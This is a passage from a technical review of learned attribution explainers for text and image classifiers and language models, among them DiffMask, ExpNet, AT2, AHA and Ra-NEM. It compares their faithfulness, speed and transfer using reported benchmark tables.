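For the sentiment classifier, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and m is 0.5. This limit is loose enough that DiffMask may hide words that strongly affect the model's confidence. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in a two-class prediction has a divergence of only 0.37.

Like L2X, DiffMask replaces the binary choice to keep or drop each word with random mask values during training, but its distribution returns exactly 0 with some probability and otherwise a value strictly between 0 and 1. A word's final score is the probability that its mask is not zero.

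The digit task shows why this design resists hindsight bias. After the network's first layer, the hidden vector for an 8 depends only on the digit and the question, so all 8s in the same input have identical vectors. DiffMask therefore cannot keep one and hide the others. It also has to keep the 1s, because these vectors don't contain the answer and the 1s could be more numerous. De Cao and colleagues knew the correct attribution for this task, which is an equal score for every digit mentioned in the question. They measured each method's distance from it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. DiffMask scored 0.00, and the other methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

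This protection probably weakens in the upper layers of a real transformer. A word's hidden vector there contains information from the whole sentence and perhaps the answer itself, so a classifier can again use that information to decide which words to discard.

De Cao and colleagues next explained BERT on sentences from film reviews. Hiding 46.3% of the input tokens barely changed the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, which was 38.3% compared with 37.9% on the full text. BERT evidently did not need those tokens to maintain its overall score, although individual predictions may have changed. DiffMask mostly kept adjectives and nouns and dropped punctuation and pronouns. The scores were stable, varying by about 0.05 between five training runs.

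De Cao and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT for question answering. One question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. An exact search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", and discarded the question. DiffMask also kept the question, the verb "practice" and the names of other places, and dropped the name of the team's hotel only after 13 to 16 layers. They interpret this as the point where BERT recognizes that the hotel is irrelevant. However, it shows only that a trained classifier can detect this from the hidden vectors at that point, and BERT itself may not use that information.

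Training on many texts saves time and also keeps DiffMask from masking everything. When De Cao and colleagues fitted it to one sentence at a time, it masked every hidden vector in every layer, because the baseline vector alone could be adjusted to reproduce that sentence's prediction. A baseline shared by thousands of sentences can't be adjusted to fit each one. De Cao and colleagues give no running times, but a new map needs one pass through the target model and DiffMask's small classifiers.

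DiffMask still has to balance the number of kept words against changes in the prediction. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removed this trade-off for a related problem, ranking the internal components of a language model. At each training step, the method draws a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scored components. This trains one ranking to work at every size, so no size penalty needs tuning. In September 2026 the method led a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. However, it learns one ranking per task rather than producing a new map for each text.

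### Shapley values for words

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, started from KernelSHAP's sensitivity to the random seed. They ran it repeatedly on the same Yelp reviews, changing only the seed. With 200 masked copies per review, a common setting, the rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.16, so two people explaining the same prediction could easily get different lists of important words. With 8,000 copies the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

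A slower method was more consistent. It adds a review's words one at a time in random order, records how the prediction changes at each step, and averages the changes over 25 orders. Scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.84, but the method took 184 seconds per review. Yang and colleagues used these scores as training targets for a second BERT. A linear layer turns each of its output vectors into one score, and training minimizes the squared difference between that score and the target.

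Yang and colleagues also adapted FastSHAP to text, but memory limits restricted them to small batches with 32 masked copies per review, so its poor results in the table are weak evidence of how well the method would perform without those limits. The correlations are with the 25-order scores. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

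| Method | Time per Yelp review | Correlation, Yelp | Correlation, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 33 s | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 123 s | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP, adapted | – | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Trained explainer | under 0.05 s | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 25 orders, repeated | 184 s | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer is more accurate than the fastest KernelSHAP setting in the table and more than 60 times faster. It also beats KernelSHAP with 2,000 copies on Yelp, but not on MNLI, where it had fewer training examples. Averaging over only three random orders gave 0.60 on Yelp, and averaging over two gave 0.41 on MNLI, both about as accurate as the explainer.

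Correlation over all words may also overstate the explainer's quality. Yang and colleagues hid the highest-scored 1% to 20% of words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. On both datasets, the explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 copies but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000. Perhaps the explainer is good at ordering the many unimportant words in a Yelp review but less good at finding the few that decide the prediction.

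Training on about 5,000 reviews was enough for good results, but computing the training scores takes 184 seconds per review, or about 255 hours in total on one graphics card. The explainer saves time over running KernelSHAP with 2,000 copies only after about 27,500 reviews. Stochastic amortization, the later method that trains on noisy estimates, could reduce this computing time.

A trained explainer always gives the same map for the same text, so random seeds are a problem for its developers but not for its users. Two training runs on the same data produced explainers whose maps had a correlation of about 0.76, so retraining can change which words appear important.

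Yang and colleagues also applied the Yelp explainer to film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the 25-order scores and took 0.017 seconds per text. KernelSHAP with 100 copies reached 0.46 and took 1.6 seconds. The target model was still the classifier trained on Yelp, and both datasets have the same two classes, so only the kind of text was new. Words like "terrible" presumably count against a film much as they do against a restaurant. Yang and colleagues still advise checking such maps before trusting them.

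Yang and colleagues replaced hidden words with padding tokens and queried the original classifier directly, without a surrogate like ViT Shapley's. The scores therefore describe the model that people actually use, including any odd behavior on texts with many hidden words. AutoGnothi's BERT explainer, by contrast, learns from a surrogate. Yang and colleagues' method needs only the target model's outputs, which is an advantage for commercial systems that provide nothing else. DiffMask and the attention-based explainers below all need access to the model's internals.

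### ExpNet: learning from marked words

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which shares its title with the L2X and LTX papers, introduced ExpNet, a far smaller explainer with only 417 trained parameters. ExpNet takes its input from the last layer of BERT, which has 12 attention heads. For each token, it uses the 12 attention weights from the class token to that token and the 12 weights in the other direction. These 24 values enter a network with 16 hidden units and one output between 0 and 1. Tokens that score above 0.5 count as important.

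ExpNet learns from rationales, the words that an annotator marked as reasons for the correct label, rather than from masked predictions. People marked the rationales for HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. For SST-2 and for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced most of the training rationales. Mihaila refined the instructions for Claude using 30 hand-marked examples per dataset.

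For each test, ExpNet was trained on two of the datasets and then explained a classifier for the third. Each dataset had its own fine-tuned BERT, so both the task and the target model's weights were new to ExpNet. This transfer is harder than applying an explainer to new texts, although all three classifiers came from the same pretrained model.

The scores measure how well the words ExpNet selects match the rationales. Precision is the share of selected words that belong to the rationale, recall is the share of the rationale's words that the method selected, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives F1 first, then precision and recall in brackets. GAE combines attention weights and gradients by fixed rules.

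| Dataset left out of training | ExpNet | Best of 12 other explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.468 (0.349, 0.707) | Grad-CAM: 0.356 (0.216, 0.987) |
| HateXplain | 0.473 (0.466, 0.478) | Grad-CAM: 0.396 (0.521, 0.320) |
| SST-2 | 0.398 (0.285, 0.660) | GAE: 0.350 (0.391, 0.316) |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three, but part of its lead comes from how many words each method had to mark. ExpNet chooses the number for each text, while the other methods always marked a fixed number, which was 15 for CoLA. Their recall of 0.88 to 1.00 shows that this covered almost all of most sentences. If a fifth of the words belong to the rationale, marking every word gives an F1 of 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33, however the method scores the words. The 12 methods' F1 scores on CoLA all lay between 0.32 and 0.36, so the comparison hardly tests how well they rank words.

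On SST-2, the other methods marked three words per text. Judging by the precision and recall, ExpNet must have marked nearly three times as many words as GAE. It found more of the rationale, but a smaller share of the words it marked were correct. The comparison would have been fairer if every method had set its own cut-off.

AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rationale word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ExpNet scored above 0.7 on all three datasets and was best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. Mihaila's explanation, which may be right, is that ExpNet learned to separate important from unimportant words, not to rank all of them. The AUROC results also suggest that the scores from some older methods contain nearly as much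 information about the rationales as ExpNet's do.

Transfer to the new task depended heavily on the input features. When Mihaila trained the explainer on BERT's hidden vectors instead of attention weights, its F1 on CoLA dropped from 0.468 to 0.198, probably because the hidden vectors contain more task-specific information. Using fewer attention weights was sometimes better. On HateXplain, the 12 weights from each token to the class token alone gave 0.503, compared with 0.473 for all 24.

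ExpNet processed 13.9 texts per second, about 13 times as many as SHAP and over 100 times as many as LIME. Displaying raw attention weights was faster, at 19.2 texts per second.

### Why agreement with rationales is not faithfulness

These F1 and AUROC scores don't measure whether BERT relied on the marked words. Annotators explain why a text deserves its label, so their rationale would be the same for every classifier. Suppose a film review says "a thrilling ride from a great director" and the classifier has learned to respond to "director" because it happened to occur mostly in positive reviews. An annotator would mark "thrilling" and "great". Training would then penalize ExpNet for giving "director" a high score, even though that score would correctly explain the classifier's prediction.

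ExpNet takes its input from the target model, so its maps can differ between two classifiers. But training rewards only the attention patterns that help predict the annotators' choices. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues declined to use human labels as evidence of faithfulness. They compared DiffMask with those labels only to see whether BERT relied on the same cues as people. Mihaila argues that plausibility is the more principled standard when people depend on the explanation, partly because removing words creates unnatural texts. That objection to word removal is fair, but agreement with annotators is still not evidence about BERT.

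Claude had to predict the label and mark the words that justified it, so its rationales are at best a good imitation of what a person would choose. On SST-2, they matched hand-marked examples with an F1 of about 0.7. They also may not reflect Claude's own reasons, since Llama 3's lists of reasons were often incomplete in the test by Puli and colleagues.

Claude may also have influenced the test data. The main text of Mihaila's paper says that two people independently annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets, but the appendix describes them verifying rationales from a language model for part of each set. If the appendix is right, the F1 scores partly measure how well an explainer trained on Claude's rationales agrees with Claude. Hiding the words that ExpNet selects and running BERT again would have tested faithfulness, but the paper reports no such experiment.

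### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also built an explainer that uses attention weights, but trained it to predict the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, explains language models that answer questions about a document or summarize it. It scores each part of the document, such as a word or sentence, by its influence on the response.

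AT2 learns one coefficient for every attention head. The score of a source s, meaning a part of the document, is

τ(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Attnₗₕ(s),

where the sum runs over all layers l and heads h. Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that the head gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its explainer consists of 1,024 coefficients.

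A model with two attention heads might be asked to name a kicker's shortest field goal from a match report in which sentence A lists his field goals and sentence B describes a touchdown. The first head's attention is 0.5 on A and 0.1 on B, and the second's is 0.1 on A and 0.6 on B. Averaging the heads ranks B first, with 0.35 to A's 0.30. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.16.

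To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid each source with a probability of one half, using an attention mask, and computed the probability p that the model would still produce the same response. They repeated this 32 times for each training example. The loss is

−correlation( sum of the visible sources' scores, ln( p / (1 − p) ) ).

If the scores could take any value for each document, the best ones would be proportional to the document's Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but weight all subsets equally. AT2 can only approximate these values because its scores must be weighted sums of attention. Correlation ignores scale, so a score of 0.51 does not correspond to any particular change in probability, but the scores are useful for comparing parts of the same document.

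Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 in two ways on texts outside the training set. First, they hid the five highest-scored sources and measured the drop in the response's log probability. Second, they hid random sets of sources and checked whether the summed scores ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. On both tests, AT2 did better than gradients or the plain average of all heads, and about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response with many masked runs. The plain average worked reasonably well for some models but very badly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

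These results refine the old dispute about attention as explanation, suggesting that some heads are informative, others are not, and averaging them hides the difference. The second test resembles AT2's training because both involve hiding random sources, so the first test is more independent.

AT2 and ExpNet are both tiny explainers that take almost the same kind of input. AT2's training signal comes from the target model. If a language model ignored the relevant sentence in a document and relied on an irrelevant one, removing the irrelevant sentence would change the response, and AT2 would learn from that change.

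Once trained, AT2 explains a response in less than half the time of one pass through Llama-3.1-8B, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate linear model for each response takes at least 32 passes. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes, so it starts to save computation after roughly 2,000 responses.

### Transfer between texts, but not between models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on examples from the task they wanted to explain and another on a general collection of instructions with documents. The general version did about as well as the specialized one on news summaries and three kinds of question answering. Coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

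The result was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this model, AT2 scores how much each source, including parts of the reasoning, influences the final answer. The general version of AT2 was trained on exam problems in law, logic and mathematics. It explained answers to reading questions and to opinion questions about world affairs nearly as well as a version trained on those tasks.

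AT2's results are the strongest evidence of transfer between tasks among these text explainers, because the tests measure the target model's behaviour and the tasks differ considerably. AT2 may transfer partly because it explains a language model whose weights stay the same across tasks, whereas ExpNet had to explain a newly fine-tuned BERT for each one.

However, the coefficients are specific to the heads of one model. Head 4 in layer 19 of Llama, for example, has no counterpart in Phi. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for Llama were spread throughout the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 separately for each model and did not try to transfer coefficients between models. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well AT2 works for much larger ones.

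AT2's maps can also help choose which passages to give a model. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asking again improved the answers, and by more than choosing passages with a separate linear model fitted to 32 masked runs. This doesn't prove that the maps are faithful, since any method that discards irrelevant passages could help, but it does show a practical use for AT2's speed.

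Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits of AT2. A sum of scores cannot represent interactions, such as those between two sentences that each state the answer. Attention also reflects all the words the model considers likely, not just the word it produced. If the next word could be "cat" with probability 0.5 or "dog" with probability 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when the response says "cat".

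### Language models that predict their own responses

A language model can also give its explanation in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainer models to predict what a target model would do if part of its input were removed. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and which answer the target would then give.

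Li and colleagues obtained the correct replies by running the target with and without the hint. The explainer learned from about 12,600 questions and was tested on about 1,400 others. When a model explains "itself", the explainer is a copy of the target that has been trained further, and the target stays unchanged. Exact match in the table requires both parts of the reply to be right. The last column is an F1 score for the first part only, averaged over the cases where the answer changes and those where it does not.

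| Target model | Explainer | Exact match | F1 for whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4% |

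Without training, the models were very poor at predicting whether a hint had changed their answers. Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint had changed its answer on about two thirds of the test questions. Asking an ordinary language model which parts of a prompt influenced it is therefore unreliable, at least for models of this size.

After training, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Li and colleagues attribute this to "privileged access", meaning that a model can draw on its own internal computations. Part of the gap could have a simpler explanation. A correct reply has to include the target's answer to the question without the hint. When Qwen is the target, a copy of Qwen can produce that answer, mistakes included, by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to predict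 Qwen's mistakes.

This matters less in the last column, where Llama's advantage in explaining itself shrinks to about 3 points, while Qwen's is still 16.5 points. A copy may again have an easier task, because a model is presumably more likely to follow a hint when its confidence in an answer is low, and the copy has low confidence on the same questions. Giving the outside explainer the target's original answers and probabilities would help show how much of the advantage comes from information about the target's behaviour and how much from access to its computations.

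In either case, the explainer is trained on the target's actual responses to changes in its input, so its accuracy is a closer measure of faithfulness than ExpNet's agreement with rationales. But the task is much narrower than producing an attribution map, because the question already names the part of the input to remove, and that part is always a hint in a fixed format. An explainer that predicts the effect of a hint may not help find an influential sentence in a long document, and Li and colleagues did not test explainers trained on hints with any other kind of input. They recommend checking such explanations with direct experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

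## 2026: Explainers trained directly on the deletion and insertion scores

Researchers trained the earlier explainers for one goal, such as Shapley values or a small sufficient mask, and judged them by another, usually deletion and insertion scores. LTX also used such scores to choose which version of the explainer to keep. Two explainers from 2026, AHA and Ra-NEM, turn the scores into the training loss. This makes the training goal match the test, but it also makes good scores on that test much weaker evidence that a map is faithful.

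Deletion and insertion are hard to train on directly because they depend only on the order of the regions. If an explainer gives the ear in the earlier cat photograph a score of 6, the whisker 3 and the grass 0, raising the ear's score to 7 changes neither the order nor the results. Raising the whisker's score also changes nothing until it passes 6, when both results jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training.

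### Sorting with a gradient

AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues introduced in April 2026, lets each region occupy several ranks at once. The sorting method behind it, Gumbel-Sinkhorn, uses the explainer's score aᵢ for each of N regions and a target value pⱼ for each rank. The target values fall in equal steps from 1 for the first rank to 1/N for the last. The method computes

Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

for every region i and rank j, adds random noise, divides by a temperature τ and exponentiates. It then rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until each adds up to one. Each entry is now the share of region i in rank j. The noise makes the explainer try out different orders during training.

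Without noise, and with AHA's temperature of 1, the three patches get these shares:

| Patch | Score | Share of rank 1 | Share of rank 2 | Share of rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6 | 0.753 | 0.233 | 0.014 |
| Whisker | 3 | 0.233 | 0.534 | 0.233 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.014 | 0.233 | 0.753 |

Adding up the first k ranks gives a soft mask for the k highest-scoring regions. The first deletion step replaces about 75% of the ear, 23% of the whisker and 1% of the grass with the fill-in colour. The second step raises these to 99%, 77% and 25%. Raising the ear's score now makes the first step replace more of the ear and less of the other regions. If this lowers the probability of "cat", the loss falls, so the gradient pushes the ear's score up.

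The spacing of the scores also matters during training. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce the same order, but the first mask hides 44% of the ear, 33% of the whisker and 23% of the grass. Schinagl and colleagues argue that such vague masks flatten both curves, so training pushes the scores of important and unimportant regions apart. That seems right, but it also means a score's size reflects how firmly the explainer ranks a region, not how much the region adds to the probability.

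The full loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks in the map.

### Regions, training cost and refinement

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and sorting them individually would require a table with 2.5 billion entries. AHA instead averages the explainer's pixel scores within the cells of a grid and sorts the cells. The grid has 7 to 28 cells along each side. Its size and position change at random during training, so the explainer cannot adapt to one grid. Larger cells also make it harder for the explainer to learn fine pixel patterns that exploit a weakness in the target model.

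Most of the changing grid's benefit comes from having fine enough cells. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.715 with the changing grid and 0.671 with a fixed 7 by 7 grid, but a fixed 28 by 28 grid reached 0.710.

The explainer consists of DINOv3, a large pretrained image model whose weights stay frozen, and a trained decoder that outputs one score per pixel. Besides the image, it receives a trained vector for the class to be explained. It does not receive the target model's features or prediction, so the target model influences the scores only through the training loss.

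Training takes one pass through ImageNet. For each image, AHA samples 16 steps of each curve instead of computing every step, so the target model runs forward and backward on about 41 million masked images. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, this equals about 120 million forward passes, excluding the explainer's own computation. RISE could explain roughly 15,000 images with the same amount of compute.

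AHA can also refine its map for each image by updating the decoder a few times on that image alone, with the same loss but no noise. Like LTX's tuning stage, this requires gradients from the target model.

### Results with and without refinement

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The target models were ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which are Base-size vision transformers with patches of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. For each model, the table compares AHA with its strongest competitor when explaining the predicted class. For both transformers, that competitor is TIS, which runs the model on many subsets of an image's tokens. All scores are averages over black, average-coloured and blurred fill-ins.

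| Target model | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| ViT-B/32 | TIS | 0.170 | 0.609 | 0.439 | 0.416 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA, one pass | 0.147 | 0.565 | 0.418 | 0.016 |
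| ViT-B/32 | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.126 | 0.608 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.352 | 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA, one pass | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.417 | 0.005 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.450 | 0.313 |

With one pass, AHA has the best deletion score for every model, but its insertion score is always worse than the competitor's. TIS is slightly better overall on both transformers, even though only AHA was trained on these scores. But AHA is about 73 times faster on ViT-B/16 and 26 times faster on ViT-B/32. Refinement puts AHA ahead overall on all three models, but leaves it only about twice as fast.

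A second comparison, which followed the test procedure of MDA, gave a different order. MDA searches for the best ranking of patches separately for each image and takes 13.6 seconds per map on ViT-B/16. Its test procedure uses 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence. The fill-in is black for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.565 for TIS, 0.624 for MDA, 0.716 for one pass of AHA and 0.756 for AHA with refinement.

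TIS went from slightly ahead of one-pass AHA to far behind. The selection of confident images and the adapted blur are likely causes of this reversal. Using different fill-ins for the two curves does not explain it, because TIS still leads on the full validation set, 0.568 to 0.547, when deletion uses black and insertion uses ordinary blur. A lead under one procedure is therefore weak evidence of a lead under the other.

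### Moving an explainer to another architecture

Since AHA's explainer receives only an image and a class, it can produce maps for any classifier with the same classes. Schinagl and colleagues tested how well it transfers between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They kept the trained explainer's weights fixed and either used its maps unchanged or refined them with three updates per image on the new target model. For comparison, they used MDA's maps for one model to explain the other. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on correctly classified images.

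| Target model | AHA trained for it | AHA moved, one pass | AHA moved, refined | MDA made for it | MDA moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 | 0.624 | 0.473 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.612 |

Moving the explainer without changes lowered the score by 9% on ViT-B/16 and 5.5% on ViT-B/32, compared with 24% and 14% for MDA's maps. After refinement, the moved explainer scored higher than the unrefined explainer trained for the target model. When both were refined on ViT-B/16, the moved explainer scored about 2% below the one trained for that model, which scored 0.756.

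This is the most direct evidence of transfer between target models for any of the image explainers, but it covers an easy case because the two transformers differ mainly in patch size and recognize the same classes. The small loss may also mean that the maps, like the classifier-agnostic ones of Żołna, Geras and Cho, are not very specific to either model. A harder test would be transfer between a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, or between two classifiers known to use different evidence.

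Schinagl and colleagues created one such difference. They trained ViT-B/16 further on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The model's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied an explainer trained for the original model. Its first map highlighted ordinary features of the class, and the circle became prominent only over five refinement steps.

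The first map could not have shown the circle's new importance, because without refinement the explainer receives the same input and returns the same map for both the old and new models. Anyone who retrains a classifier and wants to check it for shortcuts therefore needs to refine the maps or retrain the explainer. The examples show that refinement can reveal a shortcut, but they don't measure how often it does.

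### Ra-NEM: complete masks and random sizes

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues presented Ra-NEM, which also trains an explainer instead of running a separate optimization for each image. Its explainer is a decoder that takes the internal features of the frozen target model as input, so unlike AHA's explainer, it responds immediately to changes in the target model. However, it does not work with a model that has a different architecture.

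Each training step draws a random number k, adds random noise to the pixel scores and keeps the k highest-scoring pixels. The loss is the negative probability of the original class when the target model receives only these pixels. Because k varies, one ranking has to work for every mask size, as in *Matryoshka Attribution*. The hidden pixels are replaced with a constant value, a blurred copy of the image or noise, chosen at random.

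Ra-NEM applies a mask of exact zeros and ones to the target model's input, whereas AHA partly blends each region with the fill-in. To obtain a gradient, the backward pass treats the mask as a smooth function of the distance between each pixel's score and the cut-off. Pixels near the cut-off receive the largest updates, which makes sense because a small change in score could move them in or out of the mask.

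Møller and colleagues treat deletion as insertion in reverse, but their formula keeps the highest-ranked pixels visible longest, whereas the usual deletion test hides them first. Their loss therefore does not directly reward a low score on the usual test. If either the ear or the whisker is enough for the model to predict "cat", their loss is already low once one of them ranks first. AHA's loss includes the usual deletion score, so it also rewards ranking the other one high.

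Training used 10,000 ImageNet images and ten passes, with six values of k per image in each pass. For the vision transformer, this took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 other images. NEMt is an earlier trained explainer from the same group.

| Target model | Ra-NEM | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE: 0.568 |
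| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt: 0.440 |
| VGG16, a convolutional network | 0.395 | RISE: 0.532 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated gradients: 0.456 |

Ra-NEM scored best on three of the four models, although its lead over integrated gradients on the vision transformer was not statistically significant by the paper's threshold. Its ResNet50 score may also be slightly high by chance. Five repeated training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602, and using their average of 0.591 would reduce the lead over RISE from 0.039 to 0.023. On VGG16, four methods scored better than Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts its map without checking it against the target model.

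Ra-NEM took about 0.005 seconds per map for the vision transformer, compared with 11.3 seconds for RISE. Ra-NEM and AHA have not been compared on the same images and model, so we can't tell from their scores which is better.

Even with perfect optimization, a single ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of k pixels is always contained in the best set of k + 1. Suppose a cat's ear alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and each eye alone gives 0.1, but the two eyes together give 0.9, more than any other pair. The ear is then the best single patch but isn't in the best pair. Møller and colleagues accept that this nesting condition is unrealistic for many models, and point out that any single map imposes one order anyway.

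### High scores through the wrong computation

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* shows that a high insertion score can mean little when a method optimizes it directly. Its method, EQO, adjusts a nested series of masks for each image to maximize the model's score for the class at every mask size. EQO had the highest insertion scores on all networks tested, but its maps were noisy and fragmented. It could also produce the target class from an entirely black image, which contains no evidence for any class.

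The paper then tested whether the score still depended on the features behind the original prediction. For each image, it switched off internal channels of a convolutional network one by one, always choosing the channel that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. It repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and computed

ρ = insertion score without the channels / insertion score with them.

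A ρ of 0.4 would mean that 40% of the score remained. For EQO, ρ was about 0.8. The model had assigned the masked images to the right class largely through other channels, so the high score did not show which pixels mattered for the original prediction.

The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the complete image. This made the maps more coherent and restored their dependence on the original channels, but it lowered the insertion score somewhat. The drop shows that part of the score obtained without ClipGrad came from the exploit.

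These results do not transfer directly to AHA and Ra-NEM. EQO can fit a separate pattern to each image, whereas a trained explainer has to find patterns that work for thousands of images. Such exploits are therefore harder to learn but still possible, since Dabkowski and Gal's explainer learned adversarial masks in 2017. AHA's grid cells also help protect against them, but its refinement stage again optimizes for each image separately. Measuring ρ before and after refinement would show whether the improvement comes from better explanations or from rerouting.

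Ra-NEM ranks single pixels, so it has less protection than AHA. Its maps often highlight thin outlines, such as the edge of a hammerhead. Møller and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier does not need the interior. They may be right, but restoring a few pixels to a blurred image also changes it most at the edges, so the outlines could partly result from the test itself.

### Which fill-in image?

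An explainer trained on the scores is also trained on a particular way of hiding pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with different fill-ins for the hidden pixels, including constant colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill-in, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer.

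They proved that this can happen even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 2, and another has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 5. Setting each to zero lowers the output by 1.6 and 0.5 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.0 and 2.5 on average, so the second matters more. Both orders are valid, because they rank the pixels by the effects of different changes.

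Insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score arose on images unlike those the model normally receives. A method could therefore score well mainly by quickly making the image resemble normal inputs. For deletion, 80% of the score arose on more ordinary images. None of the common fill-ins both removed the information and kept the image ordinary. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a fill-in for each model that leaves the model's last internal features close to zero, which improves the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

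Møller and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by training with three fill-ins. Training with only one barely changed the result on ConvNeXt, which stayed between 0.450 and 0.468. The fill-in used for testing mattered more. Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 when zeros replaced the hidden pixels, but by 0.063 with blur. It remained ahead each time, which is good evidence that it did not merely learn one fill-in, although the size of its advantage is uncertain.

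### Tests that differ from the training goal

Most of the additional tests in the two papers closely resemble deletion and insertion. For example, Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to replace with zeros before the prediction changed. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM needed 16.8%, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but a ranking trained on masked images should do well on this test.

Their randomization test replaces the target model's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. The correlation between Ra-NEM's maps before and after was only 0.05 on average. This result is reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because scrambling the model also scrambles the features that the explainer takes as input. AHA's explainer never receives those features, so one pass of AHA would fail the test completely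 unless someone retrained the explainer.

On ViT-B/32, AHA beat MDA on ordinary insertion minus deletion (0.723 to 0.708) but lost on MAS (0.589 to 0.616), a related score that also considers the size of the attribution values. MDA has an advantage on MAS because it also optimizes the size of its values. Still, the reversal fits AHA's training, which rewards a clear order rather than values that match the effects.

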